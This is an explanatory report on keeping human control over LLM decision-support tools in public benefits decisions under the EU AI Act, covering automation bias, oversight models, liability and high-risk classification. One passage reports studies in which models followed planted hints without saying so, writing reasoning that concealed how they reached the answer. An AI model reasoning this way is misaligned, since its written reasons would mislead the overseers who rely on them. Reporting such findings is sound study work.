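# Human control over language-model decision-support tools under the EU AI Act

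## What is a language-model decision-support tool, and what does it mean to control one?

A language-model decision-support tool is software that helps a person reach a decision by producing text about the case. It uses a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in response to instructions. The person still formally makes the decision, as when a caseworker signs a letter or a judge gives a ruling. Human control means that this person and their organisation can determine how much the tool's output influences the decision. The main European Union law on this is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules for high-risk systems do not start to apply until December 2027.

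### A benefits officer and her tool

A benefits officer in an EU member state might, for example, have to decide whether a warehouse worker who resigned can receive unemployment benefit. National law in this example withholds the benefit for some months from people who resign without good cause. The file contains the application form, a letter from the employer, many emails about night shifts and a doctor's note. The officer has an LLM tool that retrieves the relevant rules, summarises the file, drafts the reasons for the decision letter and recommends whether to grant the benefit.

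The case is fictional, but agencies are working on parts of it. Kela, Finland's social security institution, uses an AI platform to sort the millions of documents that customers attach to their claims each year, according to the OECD's *Harnessing artificial intelligence in social security*. Horton's *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service innovation challenge* (2026) reports that a proposed assistant for benefits caseworkers in Britain won a civil service competition and £50,000 of technical support.

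The officer's share of the judgement depends on which function she uses. If the tool only retrieves rules, she keeps nearly all of it. She reads the provision on good cause and the file, then decides what happened and whether the rule covers it. The risk is that the search misses a relevant rule, such as an exception for health reasons, and she never looks for it.

A summary takes more control away from her. Whether someone had "good cause" depends on the facts, and the summary determines which facts she sees first and, on a busy day, which she sees at all. If it includes the resignation and the employer's letter but leaves out the doctor's note, she can apply the rule correctly and still refuse someone who qualified.

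When a tool drafts the reasons for a decision, it matters a good deal whether the officer decides before or after she sees the draft. If she decides first, she still loses some of the discipline of writing the reasons herself, because a refusal that is hard to justify on paper may be wrong. An officer who sees the draft before deciding starts from an argument for one side.

A recommendation can leave the person using the tool with only a yes-or-no choice. She may still work through the whole file herself and form her own view, in which case she keeps her full share of the decision. But the arrangement does not require this, and automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or more than its reliability warrants, makes her less likely to do so.

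*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for unemployment claims in Colorado that helps officers write follow-up questions but does not recommend an outcome. It uses two language models in sequence. The first reads the claim and suggests topics for follow-up, such as an accusation that an employee fell asleep on a night shift. The officer selects topics and can add instructions. The second model then drafts questions to the claimant or the employer, which the officer edits, deletes or adds to. In a trial, eight officers handled past claims from people who had quit their jobs, using the tool in some weeks and not in others.

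All eight said it was important to edit the drafts. Even so, the tool changed the inquiry a little, as officers who followed up asked an average of 4.3 questions with it and 3.8 without it. Two officers said it often pointed them to topics they might have missed. Reviewers who did not know how the questionnaires were produced strongly preferred the ones those two wrote with the tool. So a tool that recommends nothing can still change what an officer finds out. The change here was apparently for the better, but two people are weak evidence for any general claim.

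### How an LLM differs from a score

Agencies used decision software long before LLMs, and much of it produced a score or a flag, typically from a fixed set of fields. Magesh and colleagues recount that Michigan deployed a model in 2013 to identify fraudulent unemployment claims, which led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people. Such a tool can be badly wrong, but an auditor can calculate its error rate by comparing its outputs with what later turned out to be true.

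An LLM returns open-ended text, so an auditor has no single correct summary of the warehouse worker's file to compare with the tool's version. An error may be in a subordinate clause, or it may be a missing sentence.

The officer may also get a different answer by rephrasing the question. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) examined whether LLMs could help lawyers establish what words ordinarily mean. It gave 138 scenarios to 15 models and varied the phrasing of the question but not its content. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of scenario and model, some phrasings produced one judgement and others the opposite. This is a strict test, because one deviant phrasing makes a combination inconsistent, and the variants included awkward negated questions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) applied a milder test to LLMs that compare two answers and pick the better one. Two prompts with the same meaning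 led to different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It reworded 262 prompts about priorities, such as what to attend to first when rain starts to fall on both a watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat. Across four recent models, it detected no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living creature first. Newer models may therefore be steadier, at least on simple questions. However, this rate is an average over all the prompts, so it could stay stable even if individual answers flipped in both directions, and those flips would matter to a benefits applicant, who has only one case.

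The reasons a tool drafts may also fail to show how it reached its answer. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before answering, and readers naturally assume it shows how the model got there. Researchers can test this by planting a hint in the prompt ("the answer is C") and checking whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one trigonometry problem, a model worked backwards from the planted answer to find an intermediate value that would lead to it, but its written steps looked like ordinary forward calculation.

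Both of those models are now old, and the problem varies in severity. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than other models, although that work tested only one type of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, as it might in a long calculation. A routine benefits case may not be hard enough to require written reasoning. Case files also contain many potential hints. For example, a colleague's note reading "probably a refusal" could influence the recommendation without appearing in the reasons the model gives.

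The officer can still use the draft if she treats it as a proposed justification. She can check whether its facts match the file and whether the rule covers them. She cannot safely read it as an explanation of why the tool recommended refusal.

A tool that summarizes a file also has to select what matters in it. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, tried LLMs on service plans, which set out goals for a family, and on the casenotes that record day-to-day contact. The models could trace themes through a case but could not correctly identify which casenotes bore on the goals, especially in more complex cases. The study's explanation is that picking out those notes takes a social worker's discretion. This matters for the benefits officer because a fluent summary doesn't show what it has left out. She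 might notice a wrong date in the summary, but she has to open the file to notice that a doctor's note is missing.

### Three meanings of autonomy

Discussions of human control apply the word "autonomy" to the system, the person who decides and the person the decision is about. These are different kinds of autonomy, and one can increase while another decreases.

The AI Act applies the word "autonomy" to the system. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. *Recital 12* describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The threshold is low. The Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not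 bind the courts, give the example of a system that takes input from a person and produces a recommendation on its own. This system has some independence because no human specified the exact output. The officer's tool therefore meets this part of the definition even if it does nothing until she presses a button.

The officer's own autonomy is her freedom of judgement. She has it if she can weigh the doctor's note as she sees fit and depart from the recommendation without fearing for her performance review. The law limits this freedom, since she must apply the rules on good cause even if she dislikes them.

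For the applicant, autonomy means control over her own life. That includes having money to live on while she looks for work, knowing what the office holds against her, and being able to answer it.

Anyone who argues for keeping a human in the decision has to specify whose autonomy this is meant to protect, because the tool, the officer and the applicant can each have a different degree of it. An officer can have almost no freedom of judgement even when the tool has very little independence, for instance if management expects her to clear sixty recommendations a day. An officer with complete freedom may do nothing for the applicant's autonomy if she decides on a whim and gives no reasons. And a highly independent system that paid every clear claim within minutes might serve the applicant rather well, even though the officer had no part in the decision.

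### In the loop, on the loop and in command

EU policy usually describes human involvement in terms that come from an expert group the Commission appointed. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page presents the group's seven requirements, including "human agency and oversight", and names three ways to achieve oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command.

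With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. If the tool recommends refusing the warehouse worker's claim, nothing happens to the claim until the officer signs.

With a human on the loop, the system runs by default, and a person monitors it and can intervene. The benefits office might let the tool issue decisions on resignations by itself while the officer watches a list of the decisions and halts any that look doubtful. This is decision support only in a loose sense, because no person would decide most cases.

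A human in command controls the use of the system as a whole. At the benefits office, managers decide whether to use the tool, for which benefits, which of its four functions to switch on, and when to withdraw it. Command can be combined with either of the other arrangements. For example, managers might switch off recommendations in resignation cases but keep the retrieval of rules, and the officer would still sign every letter.

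Writers use these terms differently. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, link the terms to risk, with a human on the loop for low-risk systems and in the loop for medium- or high-risk ones. Their example of a human in command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions about safety in a clinical trial, but under the definitions above that researcher is in the loop. When an organisation says it keeps "a human in command", readers therefore need to find out what the human does.

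These terms all describe where a person sits in a workflow. An officer is in the loop whether they read every email or sign each refusal without opening the file. The officer controls the decision only if their own assessment of the case could change the result. Review that meets this standard, by someone with the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome, is called meaningful human intervention.

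### The AI Act in brief

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It prohibits some practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. It places its heaviest continuing duties on high-risk systems, which it classifies by their intended purpose or their role in a regulated product. It imposes transparency duties on some other systems and leaves the rest unregulated. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which include LLMs. The Act's classification tests determine whether a tool that only advises is high-risk. If it is, *Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a design that lets people oversee it effectively.

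Two parties have most of the duties. The provider builds an AI system or commissions one, and then supplies it to others or brings it into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sells the tool to the benefits office, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. An office that commissions a tool and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider. The officer works under the office's authority, and the office may appoint her as the overseer, the person who monitors a high-risk system and can disregard or override its output or stop the system.

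The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's timetable. The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted them in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026. Its recitals attribute the change to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first relevant standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, according to the latest update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing.

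The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the original prohibitions, AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
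| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The duties in the first four rows already apply. The most relevant one for a benefits office is AI literacy, which the Omnibus softened. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level. It also points out that the new high-risk dates are fixed, so further delays in the standards would not move them.

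The oversight duties for high-risk systems are therefore law but do not yet bind anyone. A high-risk system placed on the market or put into service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. If the officer's tool is high-risk, and her office puts it into service in 2027 before the December date and does not significantly change its design, the Act's oversight rules may not apply to it for almost three years.

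## Why should people keep a part in these decisions?

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, point out that the Act does not give human autonomy as a purpose of oversight, although the EU's earlier ethics guidelines did. However, Recital 27 mentions dignity and personal autonomy, and In Principle's legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems* treats respect for autonomy as the principle behind the whole oversight requirement.

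Lawyers and philosophers offer a wider range of reasons, which support different arrangements. Some reasons require the benefits officer to decide every claim herself, while others would be satisfied if she supervised the tool or a colleague heard appeals. If the tool came to make fewer mistakes than the officer, some of the reasons for keeping her would weaken and others would hardly change.

### Catching mistakes

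The most familiar argument is the practical one that people can recognise some of a tool's mistakes, and that correcting these does more good than people's own mistakes do harm. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed to get federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one person looked into the result.

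Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks such cases are misleading. He judges a system by the whole mix of wrong decisions it produces, and a person who reviews every result will also reverse some correct ones. He cites studies in which probation officers overrode the scores of risk-assessment tools and made the predictions less accurate. He also points to the US federal sentencing guidelines, which worked much like a simple algorithm until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then grew, and in some jurisdictions almost doubled. The sentencing evidence is weaker because, as Huq accepts, a difference between judges is not necessarily an error.

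Huq doubts that limiting human review to people who appeal a decision against them would help much. People with money or education are more likely to appeal, whether or not the tool was wrong about them, and reviewers cannot easily tell honest appellants from dishonest ones. Correcting cases one at a time may also delay fixing the tool. He would rather spend the money on audits.

Most of this evidence concerns predictions of future behaviour, where a reviewer may know little that the tool does not. The benefits officer is in a better position when she checks a summary against the file, because she can see whether the doctor's note is there. The applicant may also tell her something that no document contains. Even a tool that is more accurate than the officer on average can make mistakes that she would spot. Her review helps if she can tell which outputs to change, and experiments give mixed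 results on how often people can do this.

A more accurate tool would therefore weaken this argument without defeating it. But if the tool improved until the officer wrongly changed more good recommendations than she corrected bad ones, the argument would count against keeping her involved. The argument also doesn't require her to decide every case. Auditors could catch many mistakes by checking a sample of decisions, and people who appeal could supply facts that the tool never had.

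### Dignity and the right to a human decision

Some people object to automated decisions even when the decisions are correct. They argue that refusing someone an income is a judgement on her, and that she is entitled to have it made by somebody who can understand what it means to be in her position. Software lacks that understanding, so in their view an automated refusal wrongs her even if it gets the law and the facts right. This is the main moral case for a "right to a human decision". The best-known legal version of that right is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

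Huq concludes that a right to human involvement is meaningful only if it requires a person to exercise judgement after the tool has classified the individual. People design and train every tool, so a right to some human involvement at any stage would change nothing.

He then looks for a justification and finds none that works in general. He considers "dignity" too vague to rely on, citing a survey that found five meanings of the word in the opinions of US Supreme Court justices. He also doubts that officials treat people with more dignity than machines do. In a mass system such as welfare, an applicant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her within minutes and perhaps dislikes her. An impersonal tool would spare her that. The wish for a human decision-maker might also be a habit that the next generation will not share.

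Cary Coglianese, an administrative law scholar, takes this further in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. The essay notes that eBay customers who use its automated dispute resolution are more inclined to return than customers who never had a dispute. Coglianese expects that people may eventually demand machine decisions from government too. Huq himself proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a tool that does not rely on flawed training data and that meets common industry standards. It would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves most of the details for later work.

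In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reply that comparing flawed people with better machines leaves out the emotional and moral considerations that are special to decisions about human beings. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns that the student cares for siblings at home, and extends the deadlines. Huq's example of a curt official supports giving officials more time at least as much as it supports replacing them. Huq also admits that he cannot fully answer someone who believes that a state is legitimate only if citizens take part personally in decisions about them, though he does not find the idea compelling.

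However, a legal right does not need a flawless philosophical foundation. Shany (2023) finds that lawmakers justified new human rights with an analysis of the problem and broad political support, as well as moral claims. Political support for this right is fairly easy to show. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, lists Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa among the countries whose policies prohibit solely automated decisions by default.

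Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees with Huq that this right has failed to guarantee accuracy or protect dignity, but concludes that law should still foster human agency, and can do so "before, after, and above the loop" as well as within it. A benefits office, for example, might give claimants a say in whether it adopts a tool and a way to contest the results.

This argument for human involvement depends less on the tool's accuracy than the others do, so it would still apply if the tool improved. In its strict form, it requires a person to give every case real consideration. An officer who signs sixty recommendations a day gives applicants very little of that consideration. A milder version would entitle people to a human hearing when a decision goes against them. That seems more plausible, since few applicants would feel insulted if a machine approved their claim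 within minutes.

### Discretion and reasons

The law in the warehouse worker's case does not list every good cause for resigning, so somebody has to decide whether her circumstances amount to one. Green describes this as the permanent difficulty of what political scientists call street-level bureaucrats, such as social workers and judges, who apply public policy to individuals. They have to treat everyone alike, which favours fixed rules, but also respond to the particular case, which takes discretion. The argument for a human official is that discretion requires someone who can listen to reasons, change their mind because of them, and give reasons that the applicant can challenge.

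LLMs complicate this argument because they write reasons easily. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for a tool that reads transcripts and evidence from unemployment benefit hearings and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. The tool was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agrees signs the decision, while one who disagrees has to revise the document, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. Agreeing is therefore much less work than disagreeing, and the plan produces decisions with full written reasons that may not be the referee's own.

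Huq has two objections to the argument from reasons. First, many laws fix the relevant facts in advance, so an applicant's other reasons cannot make a difference. If a benefit requires twelve months of contributions, an applicant with only eleven does not qualify, however sympathetic the explanation. Second, even an open standard such as "good cause" tends to turn into narrower rules after thousands of similar cases, and a tool could apply those rules. Coglianese adds, quoting Huq, that governments often act without giving reasons, as when police stop someone in the street.

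But Huq also accepts that machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical element, and that many legal disputes have one. He was writing in 2020 about tools that predict outcomes from historical data. An LLM can apply an open-ended legal standard to a file of emails, so the technical limit he relied on is less certain today.

The official's legal authority is a firmer reason to keep a person in the decision. Suppose a worker resigns because scheduling software kept changing her shifts, and no court or agency has yet considered whether that is good cause. A tool can be more accurate than the officer about what the shifts were, but it is much less clear what being more accurate would mean on whether they justified resigning, because there is arguably no settled answer until someone with the legal power to decide gives one.

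The argument from discretion therefore still holds for a more accurate tool where the law leaves room for judgement, and it favours a human decision in each such case. Where the rule is closed, the argument supports little more than supervision and a route of appeal. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to general regulation of the tools. But Green notes that appeals put the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack both the means and the knowledge to appeal. The warehouse worker, for example, would have to appeal while she had no income.

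### The professional's own competence and values

Most of this debate concerns the person affected by a decision. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) examine what decision-support tools do to the autonomy of the person making it. They divide autonomy within a field of expertise into competence, the ability to make informed judgements, and authenticity, acting on values that are really one's own. They argue that AI support can damage both.

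Competence suffers immediately because the tools rarely show when they are failing. A radiologist can see that a patient has breathed during an MRI scan and knows the image will be unreliable. An AI tool usually gives no comparable sign, so its user cannot tell when to rely on it and when to question it. Over time, people may also lose skills they no longer practise. Buijsman and colleagues cite studies of this among doctors, auditors and financial professionals.

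The threat to values is harder to notice. In an experiment that Buijsman and colleagues describe, people wrote about social media with the help of an LLM that favoured one side. Their opinions afterwards tended towards the assistant's, and only 30% noticed its bias even when it contradicted what they already thought. A benefits officer who reads hundreds of drafts that take a strict view of "good cause" could likewise become stricter without deciding to. Buijsman and colleagues hold that a change of values can be authentic only if the person is at least able to become aware of it, because otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits who she is.

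Buijsman and colleagues argue that losing judgement is more serious than losing the ability to do mental arithmetic or write code. An expert who can no longer assess a case cannot supervise the tool that assesses it. Distorted values are worse still, because the person would have to use those same values to detect the distortion. The same researchers accept that people are often better off after giving up a skill to technology, as when a programmer can no longer write code unaided but produces better software with an assistant. Protecting the autonomy of staff in a benefits office would also be a poor reason to give applicants worse decisions, since the office exists for the applicants.

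People do badly when their main job is to correct a machine doing the same task, and better when they have a task of their own. The main remedy may therefore be to change the tool's role. In one test of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined the scans independently, and a patient went for further tests if either raised a concern. This saved work and improved detection, and the radiologist kept reading scans as before.

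The rules around a tool can also press people to follow it. Buijsman and colleagues discuss NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted to them. It can count painkillers that the patient bought for a pet. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises are labelled overprescribers and may risk their licences, so even a doctor who knows about the pet has a strong reason to follow the tool.

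A very accurate tool would weaken the case for preserving skills, except for people who must supervise it or sometimes work without it. It would weaken the argument about values less, because a tool can be right about the facts and still change how strictly an office treats people. Neither argument requires a person to decide every case. The officer could keep practising her judgement by regularly deciding a share of claims without the tool.

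### Someone has to answer for the decision

When an office takes away someone's income, somebody should be able to justify the decision and make amends if it was wrong. Corrêa and colleagues count this among the main reasons for oversight. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot compensate a victim, and the threat of liability cannot deter it. If a doctor reviews and confirms an AI diagnosis, the patient has somebody to hold responsible.

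The person who signs a decision may have had little control over the result. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the system and the people who built and managed it.

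One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. But newspapers blamed the accident mainly on human error, even though a pipe that helped set it off had been causing trouble for weeks and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

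A benefits officer could be in a similar position. Suppose she refuses the warehouse worker's claim, relying on a summary that left out the doctor's note. She signed the letter, but her managers set the daily target and a software company built the tool.

This objection need not defeat the argument from accountability if responsibility follows control. The officer would answer for what she had the time and information to check, her managers for her working conditions, and the provider for the tool. The argument would then still apply to a more accurate tool, because even a very good one will sometimes be wrong and somebody has to answer for its mistakes. But accountability does not require an official to decide each case, since an agency can answer for decisions it automated if the law makes it do so. Adding a signature from someone with no real control may only make it harder to see who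 was responsible.

### Who pays when an official approves bad advice?

European liability law offers mixed support for keeping people in these decisions. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces a directive from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the directive treats software, including cloud services, as a product and the providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Liability is strict, so the claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

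A patient who is harmed because a doctor approved an AI tool's wrong recommendation can claim compensation from the tool's provider, since personal injury is one of the main harms the directive covers. The new rules also make the claim easier to prove. According to *Defective By Design* (Cutajar, 2026), a court can order the provider to disclose evidence once the patient has made a plausible case, and will presume that the product is defective if the provider refuses.

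The doctor's approval should not by itself protect the provider. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, and Legal 500 gives the example of a hacker who exploits a vulnerability. The provider may have a better defence in arguing that the tool was not defective. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes a defective product as one that lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A provider could argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfect recommendations from a tool whose instructions tell doctors to check them. The rules are so new that no court has yet decided how far to accept this argument. The patient may also have a claim against the doctor or the hospital, depending on national law.

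The warehouse worker is in a weaker position. The directive covers personal injury, which now expressly includes medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as months without unemployment benefit. She may recover the benefit itself if she appeals and wins. For anything else, such as the cost of debts she ran up in the meantime, she depends on national rules about the liability of public bodies. Unless those rules help her, she bears the loss herself, even though an officer signed the decision.

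In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to close some of the gaps in national law. It formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud (2026) in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, so national law still governs most claims outside product liability. The withdrawal may matter less for tools that only advise, because the proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, as Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanwashing*. They think this exclusion gave companies a reason to say that their systems had a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human did.

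Wilson and colleagues call such language "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They trace the phrase "human in the loop" to control engineering, where signals travel from a machine to an operator and back. Most decision tools have no such return path, so the phrase, though reassuring, does not describe how the person and the tool work together. Wilson and colleagues advise readers who see it to ask what effect the human has on the decision and what evidence supports the answer. Not every organisation that uses the phrase is humanwashing, but it is fair to ask all of them these questions.

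Member states are unevenly prepared for the new product liability rules. In June 2026, Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* counted ten member states with published drafts and only one, Hungary, with an adopted law. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government said it would meet the deadline. Tools already in service stay under the 1985 directive unless a later update or modification is substantial enough to bring them under the new one.

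### Green's case against oversight policies

Green, then at the University of Michigan, makes the broadest criticism of human oversight, which applies to nearly all the arguments above. Green collected 41 laws, bills and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven, including the Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act, require human involvement to be "meaningful" or warn against superficial involvement.

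Green first concludes that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Giving officials discretion is more substantial, but they often use it badly. American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have often been harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

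Policies that require meaningful review do not solve the problem. They generally call for reviewers who are free to disagree with the tool, understand it and weigh all the relevant information themselves. Many officials are already free to disagree. Explanations of a tool's output often fail to help and can increase trust in wrong answers, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Green thinks the task itself is close to contradictory, because an agency adopts a tool on the grounds that it predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to check the predictions.

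*State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates the contradiction. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a tool that may not change any decision is useless, and that the court should have kept the scores from judges altogether if it did not trust them.

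Green also concludes that oversight policies do harm even when everyone follows them properly, because they make a poor tool look safe enough to adopt and shift blame from the people who chose it to the people who use it. For example, Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When critics raised concerns, the service described the algorithm as merely a second opinion for its staff. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

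Green therefore wants institutions to justify a tool before they use it, first by showing in writing that it is acceptable. Green would rule out some uses, such as predictive policing, however accurate the tools became. For other uses, whether a tool is acceptable depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. Green judges trustworthiness by rigorous testing and by openness about the tool's code and training data, with a higher standard for more serious decisions.

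| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is not very trustworthy | Mainly or only people decide; the tool helps only where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| The tool is trustworthy | Mainly or only the tool decides | Mainly or only people decide; the tool helps only where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the tool, the agency must also test the two together. It would start with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then repeat them with the professionals who will use the tool. It would publish the results, and a democratic body would have to approve the plan. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The agency would then keep monitoring how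 staff use the tool, for example by checking whether overrides differ by race.

This is a strong criticism of the claim that people catch mistakes, but most of the evidence for the criticism comes from risk scores and facial recognition. Reviewing an LLM's summary is a different task, and may be easier where the officer can compare the summary with the file. Green also accepts that better designs could improve oversight, for example by asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the tool's advice. A small municipality may not be able to run the proposal's two rounds of experiments, and an update can change the LLM soon after the tests end.

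Approval by a council also leaves an individual applicant with nobody to hear her reasons. Green's scheme allows for this by leaving decisions that need much discretion mainly to people. In the warehouse worker's case, the officer would decide about good cause without a recommendation until tests showed that officers made better decisions with one. The office could probably justify using the tool to retrieve rules much sooner, because testing whether it finds the exception for health reasons is fairly simple.

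## When does a tool that only advises count as high-risk?

Under the AI Act, a tool that only advises is high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the sensitive uses the Act lists, unless its task is so limited that it does not materially influence the decision. Deciding who receives unemployment benefit is a listed use, so whether the benefits officer's tool is high-risk depends on what it does for her. It is high-risk if it recommends refusing the warehouse worker's claim, but probably not if it only looks up the rules on resignation. A tool that writes summaries or drafts reasons is harder to classify.

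The most detailed reading of these rules is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. According to Legal 500, it had not adopted a final version by 20 November. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a blog post by the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the final version is due by the end of the year.

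Even the Commission's final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach (*EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*).

### The list of sensitive uses

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, that needs an independent safety assessment under other EU law. A tool that recommends treatments to a doctor can be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs such an assessment. The Digital Omnibus added that AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

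Tools for caseworkers, recruiters and judges come under Article 6(2), which refers to the stand-alone uses in Annex III. The annex names eight areas, including employment, essential services and the administration of justice, and gives an exhaustive list of uses within them, so a tool is not high-risk merely because it is used in one of these areas. For example, the European Commission considers a system outside the list if it only identifies which official in a benefits office should handle a claim, because it does not evaluate anyone's eligibility.

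Point 5(a) of the annex covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Unemployment benefit is one of the draft's examples. A tool that only evaluates eligibility is covered even if it has no part in the later decision to pay. A tool is also covered if a private contractor uses it on the authority's behalf.

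The officer's tool stays on the high-risk list even though she signs the decision. The Commission reasons that only the intended purpose counts at this stage, and a person's involvement does not change that purpose. Human oversight is a duty that follows from the classification. If it could also prevent the classification, a provider could escape the duty to make oversight effective by promising that somebody would be there. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) draws the same conclusion about recruitment, where a tool that screens CVs or ranks candidates can be high-risk even though a manager formally makes the final decision.

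### The four conditions of the filter

A tool on the list can still avoid the high-risk rules through the filter in Article 6(3). The provider has to show that the tool's intended task meets at least one of four conditions:

- (a) it is a narrow procedural task;
- (b) it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- (c) it detects decision-making patterns, or deviations from earlier ones, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
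- (d) it prepares for an assessment in one of the listed uses.

The filter assumes that such tools do not materially influence decisions, which under Recital 53 means that they do not affect the substance of a decision, and thereby its outcome. The European Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A provider whose tool meets none of them cannot claim an exception by arguing that the tool is harmless for some other reason.

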